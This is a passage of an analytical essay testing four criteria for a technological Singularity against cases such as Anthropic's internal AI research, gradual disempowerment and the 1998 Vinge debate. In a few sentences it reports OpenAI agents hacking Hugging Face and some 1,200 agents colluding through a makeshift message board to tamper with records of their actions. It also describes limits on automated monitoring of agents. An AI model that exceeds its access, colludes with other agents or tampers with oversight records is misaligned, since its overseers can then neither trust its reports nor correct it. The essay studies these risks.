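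A googolplex is 10^(10^100). Suppose the sentence had a shorter proof. The sentence would then be false, and Peano arithmetic could establish this by checking the proof symbol by symbol. Peano arithmetic would therefore prove both the sentence and its negation, which would make it inconsistent. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true and has no proof that short.

Peano arithmetic can still prove the sentence by an exhaustive check that no string of fewer than a googolplex symbols is a proof of it. But the reasoning in the previous paragraph is short, and adding a single axiom, "Peano arithmetic is consistent", turns it into a formal proof of manageable length.

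In its general form, the theorem applies to two consistent systems that can express basic arithmetic, one stronger than the other. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, there is a sentence whose shortest proof has length L in the stronger system but is longer than f(L) in the weaker one. Greater speed does not make up for this difference, because even a million-fold speed-up only reduces 10^(10^100) steps to 10^(10^100 − 6).

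The effect also appears in statements that aren't about their own proofs. The mathematician Harvey Friedman found a statement about sequences of trees (branching diagrams) whose shortest proof in Peano arithmetic has at least A(1000) symbols, where A(0) = 1 and A(n+1) = 2^A(n). A(4) is 65,536, and A(5) has nearly 20,000 digits. The same statement has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, which also allows reasoning about sets of numbers.

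The theorem is about formal systems, and nobody has shown that people are related to any machine as Peano arithmetic is to a stronger system. Mathematicians are not confined to one set of axioms, and they found the short proofs in both examples. Anyone who uses a stronger system also has to trust its extra axiom. The theorem does establish that two reasoners can differ by more than any difference in speed, even when both could in principle reach the same conclusion.

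### Whether enough speed amounts to quality

Some readers of Bostrom doubt that better thinking differs in practice from faster thinking. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, though very slowly. So a quality superintelligence would seem to do nothing that a patient person could not, and its advantage would be speed.

This argument leaves out where the program comes from. A clerk who has never heard of Gaussian elimination can follow written instructions for it, but the clever part is in the instructions. Without them, the clerk is back to trying 2^n settings. (Whether the clerk could come to understand any such program is a question about universality, the claim that a general reasoner can follow any explanation given enough time and memory.)

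The objection has better support from history. Human brains have changed little in the past ten thousand years, yet in that time people have gone from the first farms to quantum mechanics. Population growth, writing and accumulated knowledge account for most of that progress. A community of fast software minds could presumably make similar progress, and it would have other advantages. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, lists work without breaks, easy copying, direct sharing of complex ideas and editable source code. The last differs from the others because editing can change how a mind thinks as well as how much thinking it does, which is the kind of rewiring Vinge had in mind for the dog.

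Vinge conceded part of the objection in 1998, when he discussed uploads, which are human minds copied into software. He wrote that if speed were their only advantage, uploads would not become much greater within themselves, and even if immortal, they would remain within the limits of "the original blueprint". But outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity.

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid rise in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence itself rises far beyond the human level. He considers a virtual world in which everything speeds up uniformly. Its inhabitants could not notice the change, because their clocks would speed up too and each problem would take as many steps as before. People outside would soon find the inhabitants' activity too fast to follow and might easily mistake its speed for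 great intelligence, although nobody inside had become any cleverer.

In the 1998 debate, the philosopher Max More argued that fast minds would achieve less than people imagine. He accepted that weak superhumanity would probably follow easily from human-level AI. But a very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, get slower minds to cooperate, and deal with institutional delays. It would also still have a human's limited imagination and difficulty with long chains of reasoning. He thought that a few such minds would make little difference to the world, while millions working together would improve it quickly but without a radical break.

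Amdahl's law quantifies More's point. If a research project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thinking makes it only ten times faster.

The same difficulty affects a well-known argument for runaway speed, which Hutter quotes from an early essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, and AI systems take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. These AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed becomes infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces a model of this kind to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, and calls it instructive. It adds that physics limits how far the process can go, and that producing each new generation of chips takes time.

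Even a modest manufacturing delay keeps the machines from ever reaching infinite speed. If factories need at least three months per generation, however fast the designers think, the first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one takes 3 months. After four years the machines are 32 times as fast as at the start.

In his short essay *Superintelligence*, which has the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) says human brain power is arguably the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. This is compatible with More's view, because brain power may have been the main limit so far, but something else will take its place once thinking becomes fast and plentiful.

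If people could solve a problem with more time and more colleagues, the objectors are right that it hardly matters to an outsider whether the machine is faster or better. This probably covers most engineering. More's argument holds for work that has to wait for cells to grow or for other people to agree. It is weaker in mathematics and software, where a machine can test many of its ideas at its own speed. It is also weaker for minds that are better and not just faster, because a scientist who chooses the right experiment first does not have to wait for the results of the wrong ones.

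### Speed and quality in recent AI work

Jarred Sumner, the programmer who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, ported it in 11 days with the help of AI. Porting software means rewriting it for a different language or system while keeping its behaviour the same. The old version shows what the new one has to do, and programmers know how to do such work, though a large project normally takes them far longer. On the test above, this is evidence of speed and numbers, because a human team with more time would also produce a port.

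Anthropic's training-code task is harder to classify. The company gives its models a program that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. The score measures how fast the resulting program runs, not how fast the model thinks. A model could earn a high score by using well-known techniques that a good engineer would also find with a few more days, or by inventing a method the engineer would have missed. The speed-up alone doesn't show which happened, so someone would have to read the code or give engineers extra time and see whether they catch up.

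Research is a better test of quality because it depends more on choosing what to try. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work, who knew the questions well, rejected both of the resulting pieces of research. A further run on one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

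This is what one would expect from systems whose speed at carrying out research has improved more than their judgement about which research is worth doing. But there were only two case studies, and researchers may judge a machine's work harshly when it approaches their own question differently. Stronger models have also appeared since, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026 and does not establish a lasting limit.

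In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. If Claude formed the key idea from public data that biologists had studied for years without seeing it, this would be good evidence of the quality of its thinking. The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reports that a group in Copenhagen objects that it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have done little more than work quickly through the group's findings. A full record of what Claude received, and when, could show who had the idea first.

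The mathematical results are more likely to reflect better thinking, because strong mathematicians had failed to solve the problems for decades. Even so, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was partly due to the number of agents working on it, which together may have put in as many hours as 400 people working full time for a year.

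## Control of social and economic systems, and wide deployment

If a theorem prover produced better ideas than any living mathematician and worked faster, but only answered mathematicians' questions, it would meet the first two criteria for the Singularity within mathematics. Journals would fill with new results, and some mathematicians would look for other work. Nobody else's wages, taxes or rights would change until a person applied one of its theorems.

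The theorems could still matter a great deal. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. A mathematician could find the smaller factor by asking the prover whether it lies in the lower half of the possible range, then repeatedly halving the part that contains it. For a 2,048-bit number, a common size, this would take about 1,024 questions. Each is an ordinary question in number theory, but together the answers would let the mathematician forge someone's digital signature.

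Even then, the mathematician chose the number, asked the questions and decided what to do with the answers. If mathematicians stopped using the prover, its influence would end. It might change history as the printing press did, through what people did with it, but it would not control any social or economic system.

### Dominant and Limited AI

In the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, Michael Nielsen pointed out that Vinge's conclusions required machines to be not only superhuman but also what he called Dominant AI, which seizes control of every area where humans regard their own dominance as important. A Limited AI might be just as intelligent but dominate only some niche that people hardly occupy. The theorem prover is even more limited. It does not dominate mathematics in this sense, because mathematicians still choose the questions.

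Nielsen thought it far from certain that superintelligent machines would become dominant. He noted that the physicist Richard Feynman, despite his intelligence, never ran for president. Both people and bacteria could be called dominant on Earth, depending on the measure, and superhuman machines might likewise have goals that do not compete with those of people. Human life would then continue much as before in the areas people care about.

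The Feynman example shows that intelligence doesn't imply a wish to rule. It is a weaker guide to machines that companies build and sell to do human jobs, because an employer can put such a machine in charge whether or not it wants anything. The word "seizes" therefore makes the control criterion too narrow, since people could also give machines control of much of economic and social life.

### From use to irremovability

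The committee that sets a central bank's interest rates could use an AI system to forecast inflation, but still debate the rate as it always has. It could also ask the system to recommend a rate, and adopt the recommendation at every meeting for ten years. Parliament could pass a law letting the system set the rate itself. The bank might later be unable to take the power back, because its economists had left and every commercial bank had built its own software around the system's decisions.

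The ten years of agreement are the hardest to interpret, because the minutes would look the same whether or not the committee was checking the recommendations. The members may check each one and find it sound, in which case people are still in control. Or they may have stopped checking in the second year, or never been able to check, and now just sign. The bank could find out by occasionally slipping a bad recommendation into the papers and seeing whether anyone objects.

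*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a whole government in this position. Politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, though they may need other AI systems to understand what they are reviewing.

Machines control a system when their decisions determine what happens and people cannot overrule or replace them without consequences they would find unacceptable. An electricity grid meets only the second condition, because a modern country could not do without it but it does not make decisions. A share-trading program meets only the first, because it makes thousands of decisions a day but the firm that owns it can easily switch it off. To meet the criterion, machines would have to control much of the economy and government, not just one bank.

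### Seizing control

Machines could gain control suddenly, against the wishes of the people who had it. Anders Sandberg, who also took part in the 1998 debate, asked what would make a technology "dominant", so that its first owner had practically unlimited power over everyone else. His conditions were demanding. Other technologies must be unable to stop it, including simple methods such as hiding and infiltration. The owner must be able to detect attempts to develop a rival technology and be far enough ahead to prevent them. The owner must also be willing to use the technology to dominate others, even if desperate opponents might strike back irrationally.

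The United States had nuclear weapons first but could not stop other countries from building them. Sandberg expected that the inventors of superintelligence would also be unable to keep it to themselves, because they would have rivals, and earlier research and prototypes would be widely known. A small group would also lack the specialists needed to stay ahead in every field, and hiring them would make it a large group.

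The point about specialists is weaker for AI than for other technologies, since copies of one capable system could fill most of the posts. The conditions about detection and hiding are harder to overcome, because a system might design better weapons than anyone else and still not detect activity hidden in a basement on another continent.

AI systems have already acted against their makers' wishes on a smaller scale. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI had lost control of some agents' actions, but it could still stop training them. The agents had not taken over any institution, and OpenAI could do without them.

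Sandberg's conditions also assume that a single system becomes dominant. Thousands of competing systems with different makers and owners could together run most of an economy without any of them being dominant in his sense.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe how that might happen without a seizure of control. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do for two reasons. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions depend on people, which may matter more. Firms need workers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed near 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%.

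Competition then begins to push firms to replace people with AI. Once an AI system makes better and faster decisions about investment or suppliers than a human manager does, a firm that insists on human approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Training a person takes years, while copying software takes only computing power. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and meet safety rules for human staff, but few comparable rules cover AI. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so fewer people can do those jobs even if employers want to hire humans.

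Next, people lose income as money that used to go to workers goes to the owners of AI systems or to the systems' running costs. Production then shifts toward what that money buys. Wages may be a poor early sign of this change. In a simplified model in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before machines have taken over the last tasks.

Wide deployment of AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some oil-rich states can ignore theirs. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which restrains a government that fears they will. Replacing soldiers with automated weapons that work as intended would remove that restraint.

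Culture also loses a safeguard. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but one that machines spread could survive the harm it does to people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep each other in check, because a remedy in one place often moves the problem elsewhere. For example, if voters get the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, people can afford food and rent, but they depend on a state that no longer depends on them. AI companies can also spend part of their profits on lobbying against the tax.

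Gradual loss of control, in this account, does not require any machine to plot against people, and each machine may do exactly what its user asks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classifies it as unintentional, involving many systems and no single defining event.

People might not feel poorer at first. Suppose they direct 95% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct 5%. If human-directed spending grows by 2% a year and AI-directed spending by 20%, then after 20 years people will be spending almost 50% more than before, but their share of the total will have fallen to 42%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

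Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in this story every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that real societies quarrel over new technology, and that what people expect of it can matter as much as what it does, as when depositors' fears cause a sound bank to fail. The expected arrival of powerful AI could therefore cause an upheaval before the machines are able to take over anything. He calls this a "social singularity", after which the path might branch or reverse.

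This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they discuss strikes, boycotts and protests, but mainly to explain why these would become less effective. They say much less about what happens if people use these tactics early. Their best answer to Jedlička is that a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If so, the outcome depends on whether people organise while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička's historical examples show that people can redirect a technology, but they involve technologies that people still had to operate.

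Gradual disempowerment could also happen without machines taking control. If a few thousand shareholders ended up owning the AI systems and telling them what to do, most people would have lost their influence to those shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues think the shareholders' control would also weaken, because AI labour would be too fast and complex for anyone to oversee. That seems plausible for owners who can't tell good advice from bad, though they could still give their systems simple instructions and sell the ones that disobeyed.

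### Copies, breadth and depth

A technology can be widespread because many copies of it exist, because people use it for many purposes, or because they rely on it heavily. Pocket calculators are numerous and used in many trades, but most owners could manage without one for a week. Air traffic control software runs in relatively few places and does one job, but flights stop when it fails.

Counting copies works poorly as a measure of how widely an AI is deployed, because a single model on a company's servers can hold millions of conversations. The number of sessions running at once is a better measure. How deeply people rely on the AI is easiest to see during an outage, from what stops within the first hour and within a week.

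Sandberg used mobile phones as an example of how the use of a technology spreads. In the 1980s, Swedes called the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear", because hardly anyone else had one. By 1998 a large share of the population did, and owning one was no longer a sign of status. The number of users of a new technology typically rises slowly, then steeply, and levels off when most people have it. Deep dependence tends to come later, after people have discarded the alternative. For example, it was easy to do without a mobile phone while there were still phone boxes.

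Wide deployment does not guarantee control. A copy of the theorem prover on every phone in the world would still only answer questions. A system that set a country's interest rates would control something important even if only one copy were running.

### A surge and its bottlenecks

Max More extended his argument about fast minds to superintelligence and concluded that the world should expect "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money to change the world, and that as it became part of the economy it would speed up the organisations around it somewhat, but would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that firms had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

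Amdahl's law limits machines that take over part of a process in the same way as it limits people who share a job. Suppose a city needs 100 weeks to plan a tram line, with 90 weeks of surveys, design and paperwork and 10 weeks of public consultation. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, planning takes 19 weeks, a speed-up of about 5.3. If AI makes that part a hundred times faster, planning takes 10.9 weeks. Even if AI did that part instantly, the consultation would still take 10 weeks, so no improvement to the AI can make the whole process more than ten times as fast.

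The city could raise this limit by shortening the consultation, which is a political decision. It could also consult on twenty tram lines at once, since the limit applies to the time each plan takes, not the number of plans. A tenfold speed-up is also very large. Across the whole economy, it would fit a century of change into ten years, and More's word "surge" would seem too weak.

Hal Finney, another participant in the 1998 debate, suggested that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Some people would push ahead while others held back, a strain he called "social shear". Robin Hanson answered that economies have always had more ideas than they could put into practice. That is true, but a much larger backlog could still change who benefits, because whoever can act on new ideas first gets further ahead.

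AI companies now make More's point themselves. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that even with more intelligence, people cannot find out early what a drug does over decades of use, or hold an election before the constitution allows it. They expect such bottlenecks to set the pace of most people's lives even if AI learns to improve itself without help.

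### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people adopt it, and they reject treating it as a separate species. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class. They find superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent.

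In slides for a talk, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the diffusion of those products, which starts with early adoption and proceeds to adaptation. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. Individuals who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. Adaptation comes when people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own timescale, so a sudden advance in models need not produce a sudden change in the economy. Narayanan also sees a large gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

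Electricity is the standard example of slow adaptation. Early factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Unlike an electric motor, an AI system might be able to help a firm reorganise around it. New companies also have no old habits to change. Anthropic claims that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but if it is even partly true, new firms could spread the technology faster than old ones adapt to it.

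Some replies are less convincing. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is still popular mainly because people would like it to be true. People may well want that, but their wanting it doesn't show that the essay is false. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call it "strange" that interest in their essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because their thesis never depended on one model being weak. For the same reason, an impressive model does not refute it.

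The four criteria set no deadline for the Singularity, so it is compatible with slow diffusion. The more important disagreement is about who will be in charge when diffusion is complete. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control and to spend more and more of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that pay for supervision to lose to firms that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor's future is stable if supervision is cheap or if regulators require it of everyone, but probably not if it is expensive and optional. Competition between countries makes it harder to require supervision of everyone, because a regulator in one country can't impose the cost on firms in another.

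### AI that only its maker uses

Some AI systems may matter most before anyone outside the company that made them can use them. If a company keeps its best model for its own research, the model has few users and by most measures is hardly deployed. But that research produces the next models, which millions of people may use. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports workshop participants' findings, which start from the observation that AI is increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies.

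Anthropic has published the most detailed figures in its R&D Automation Index, which it calls a prototype. The index estimates how much of the company's own AI research and development its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which Epoch AI developed and which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

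In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. The company was running many copies and apparently relied on them deeply, but these figures cover only that company.

An AL4 system "leads" a task in a weaker sense than controlling it. The system decides much about how to do the task, but a person still assigns it and can stop the work. *When AI builds itself* gives an example in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Over about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work. They designed every experiment,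 but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Human supervision of the agents is also limited. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, which passes about 50 of them to people. People see other transcripts too, because staff watch the agents they work with. But machines do most of the routine checking, and 30,000 agents write more than people could read.

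The index has weaknesses as evidence. Anthropic chose the method and drew on its own records, including messages on Slack, its internal chat system. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the company also used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which would help. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. The report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing METR criticised, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Although this review predates the index, it is a good reason to wait for the outside evaluators.

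A high score would not measure how much faster research was going, either. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and people then could not review the code fast enough. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If writing code had taken half of an engineer's time, writing it eight times faster would make the engineer only about 1.8 times as productive.

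Estimates of the overall effect differ widely. In a March poll, the median Anthropic researcher reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observes. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a lower figure, guessing that making staff about five times faster would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would nearly double progress, which is the paper's reason for doubting that the gain is really fourfold.

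A model with few users can also affect outsiders directly. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic security programme, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in software that people everywhere rely on, including many who have never used an AI model. Repairing the flaws then became the bottleneck.

AI that stays inside one company does not meet the four criteria, however good it is, just like the ultraintelligent machine in a locked room. So if a company's systems became able to design their own successors, the most important step might occur while surveys of AI use showed nothing unusual. Internal use is therefore worth tracking separately, as an early sign of what may be deployed later.

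### What the adoption figures measure

The best-known adoption figures count users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who hands over a whole job, so the figure is a poor measure of how much people rely on ChatGPT.

Firms have adopted AI less widely than the public excitement might suggest. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and by the economist Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). These figures count firms regardless of how much they use AI, so they would include both a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot and a bank that automates its lending.

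Large companies are further along. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Agents carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, so this comes closer to measuring delegation. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That fits More's account of computers in business, which brought gains only after reorganisation. But the agents may not be very useful, or competition may be passing the savings on to customers, and the survey figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

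The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* attributes 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share code, to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The figure shows how much the agent writes, but not who decided what the software should do or whether anyone read the changes.

None of these figures measures control. Anthropic's index comes nearest, because it distinguishes work that people direct closely from work they only supervise. The company's Economic Index makes a related distinction for its customers. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) treats the autonomy people give Claude as a separate quantity from the difficulty of the task and Claude's success at it. People can therefore use Claude heavily while giving it little autonomy, as when a programmer consults it all day but makes every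 decision.

Kulveit and colleagues propose more direct measures, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and how much money they spend without supervision. The first would be hard to collect, since a board that always follows its software's advice will still record the decisions as its own. The second is easier, because a firm could search its payment records for purchases that no person approved.

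## Whether the criteria mark a threshold

Machines could meet one of the four criteria decades before the others, and the Singularity would begin only when they met the last one. If machines surpassed the best human teams but took another thirty years to gain control of much of the economy, historians would date the Singularity to near the end of those thirty years, and they would probably disagree about the decade.

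### Six cases

The table applies the criteria to six cases. The sped-up minds are software copies of human minds that run a million times faster than a brain. The confined oracle is a superhuman machine that can only answer questions. The laboratory system is equally capable and can act freely, but only inside the company that built it.

| Case | Superhuman problem-solving | Better thinking | Control | Wide deployment | Most disputable point |
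|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | In chess only | In chess only | No | Many copies, little dependence | Whether number of copies counts as deployment |
| Large firm or market | Beyond any one person | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Whether it is a machine at all |
| Sped-up human minds | Yes, against a deadline | No | Not by speed alone | Depends on their number | Whether enough speed amounts to better thinking |
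| Confined oracle | Yes | Yes | No | No | Control, if people always follow its answers |
| Superhuman system in one laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | No | Deployment, if its successors spread |
| Frontier systems of late 2026 | In parts of mathematics, often with human direction | Probably, in the same places | No | Wide, mostly shallow | How much of the mathematics is the machines' own |

The oracle's "no" on the control criterion depends on how people use its answers. If a finance minister sent the oracle's budgets to parliament unread every year, the oracle, though still confined, would decide how the country spends its money.

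The sped-up minds show a weakness in the criteria. If a billion of them ran every company and ministry on Earth, they would have control and wide deployment, and they would solve problems faster than any human team. But a person given a million times as long could do the same work, so the minds would fail the test of better thinking and, by definition, there would be no Singularity. The distinction would make no difference to someone who had lost a job to them. The best defence of the definition is that this situation would probably not last, because minds that fast might soon design something better than themselves.

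The frontier systems are still marked "no" on control despite the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the agents did not take over any institution. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

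### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

Damien Sullivan, a participant in the 1998 debate about Vinge's essay, argued that the Singularity has already happened, as far as superhuman beings and achievements are concerned. He described Western civilisation as a "Great Market" of many minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. People in it form companies, dissolve them and recombine the pieces. During the Second World War they turned much of it to weapons production, and afterwards they dismantled most of that production.

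Sullivan had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and concluded that firms already make things too complex for one mind to grasp. A chief executive makes decisions based on more prior work than any one person could do. Sullivan thought that linking brains directly would transform life for individuals but would only make firms, which are already larger minds, more efficient. Vinge recalled that as early as 1982, an audience member at an AI conference thought this version of the singularity had happened centuries before.

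Markets come close to passing the test of control. If a government fixes the price of bread below the cost of baking it, shops soon run out, and no country could abolish trade without consequences its people would find unacceptable.

The best reply to Sullivan is that people do nearly all of a firm's difficult thinking, so a firm at its best performs as well as the best human team with tools. Machines have to beat that standard, but a firm can't, because its own best performance sets it. People also still steer markets, though very unequally, through what they buy and what work they will do.

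A firm is also limited by its people, because it cannot copy its best engineer as a company of AI systems could. Nobody understands the whole of a 747, but someone understands each part and can explain it to a colleague. By contrast, no person could read all of the 2016 computer proof that settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, a question about colouring whole numbers, because it takes up about 200 terabytes.

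This reply gets weaker as firms replace people with machines. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, describes superintelligent AI as a broad range of services, including the development of new services, rather than a single self-improving agent. A firm that bought more of these services every year could turn from a human team into a machine without anyone being able to say which month it happened.

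### Fog and the moving horizon

Vinge early on described the singularity as an opaque wall across the future. Robin Hanson replied that he saw no wall, only the usual fog of possibilities, which gets thicker with distance. He accepted that new kinds of minds might thicken it further. He also pointed out that Vinge liked to think about what would come afterwards, which suggested that Vinge did not really believe in the wall either.

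If change is fast enough, a gradual loss of predictability can look like a sharp threshold. Suppose that each year 3% of what a forecaster correctly believes about society goes out of date. Half of it will still be true after about 23 years. If society changed ten times as fast, half would be out of date in a little over two years, which might as well be a threshold for a student choosing a career. But predictions about things that change slowly would still last longer than others, whereas a true threshold would make everything beyond it equally hard to predict.

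Unpredictability is not one of the four criteria, so the Singularity could have a date even if Hanson is right about the fog, and the future only gradually becomes harder to predict. But people could not then expect to identify that date by a sudden failure of their forecasts.

Alexander Chislenko, another participant, preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on where the observer stands and moves as the observer does. He thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had no useful model of how modern civilisation develops and would find a future with more and smarter machines about as confusing as the present.

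Chislenko also distrusted steep curves. People had been excited in turn by the growth of population, of energy use and of travel into space, and then by computer memory and speed. He suspected that they notice a quantity most when it is about to peak. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. (A boy of 1.1 metres would pass 5 metres in about 11 years.)

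Another contributor concluded that the singularity is always in the future, because people see further as they advance. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human would regard it more as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child, which one could call an enhancement of the embryo, though that hardly describes what happens.

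Chislenko was right that comprehension depends on the observer, but the criteria depend on the observer much less. Whether a machine designs drugs better than the best human teams does not depend on whether a shepherd or a chemist is asking. Control is a partial exception, because it depends on which consequences people would find unacceptable, and they may disagree about that.

### Uneven progress

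Machines overtake people in different fields at different times, which is another reason to doubt that there is a sharp threshold. Chan and colleagues say that AI systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and computer security long before they become superhuman in general. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks, taken from the company's own research, that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

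If machines overtook people in one field after another over thirty years, nobody would notice the day they came to lead in most fields, just as nobody would notice the day most homes in a country first had electricity. Machines would overtake people across these fields in a shorter period if they mastered AI research early and used it to improve at everything else. Chan and colleagues think AI research may well be among the first kinds of work machines take over, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success.

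### The case for a discontinuity

Eden includes discontinuity in his formula for the singularity, along with acceleration and superintelligence, though he allows the break to last from a few hours to several decades. He supports this by quoting Sandberg's remark that a tiny gain in problem-solving and group coordination was enough for humans to leave the other apes far behind. This is good evidence that a small difference in ability can have enormous effects, but weaker evidence that they come suddenly, since humans lived in small bands with stone tools for most of their history.

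Amdahl's law provides a better argument. If machines did 90% of AI research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could be at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. At 100%, human working speed would no longer limit the pace, although computing power and the length of experiments still would. Automating the last 1% could therefore change the pace of research far more than automating the first 50%.

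Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives the most detailed case against explosive growth. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave people far behind. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year, or twenty years if intelligence doubled every two years. Most writers therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

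Thorstad points out that a famous model from 1960 predicted an infinite human population by 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion.

He expects machine intelligence to meet similar resistance. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law continued only because companies spent far more money and labour. Physical limits also matter, since the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

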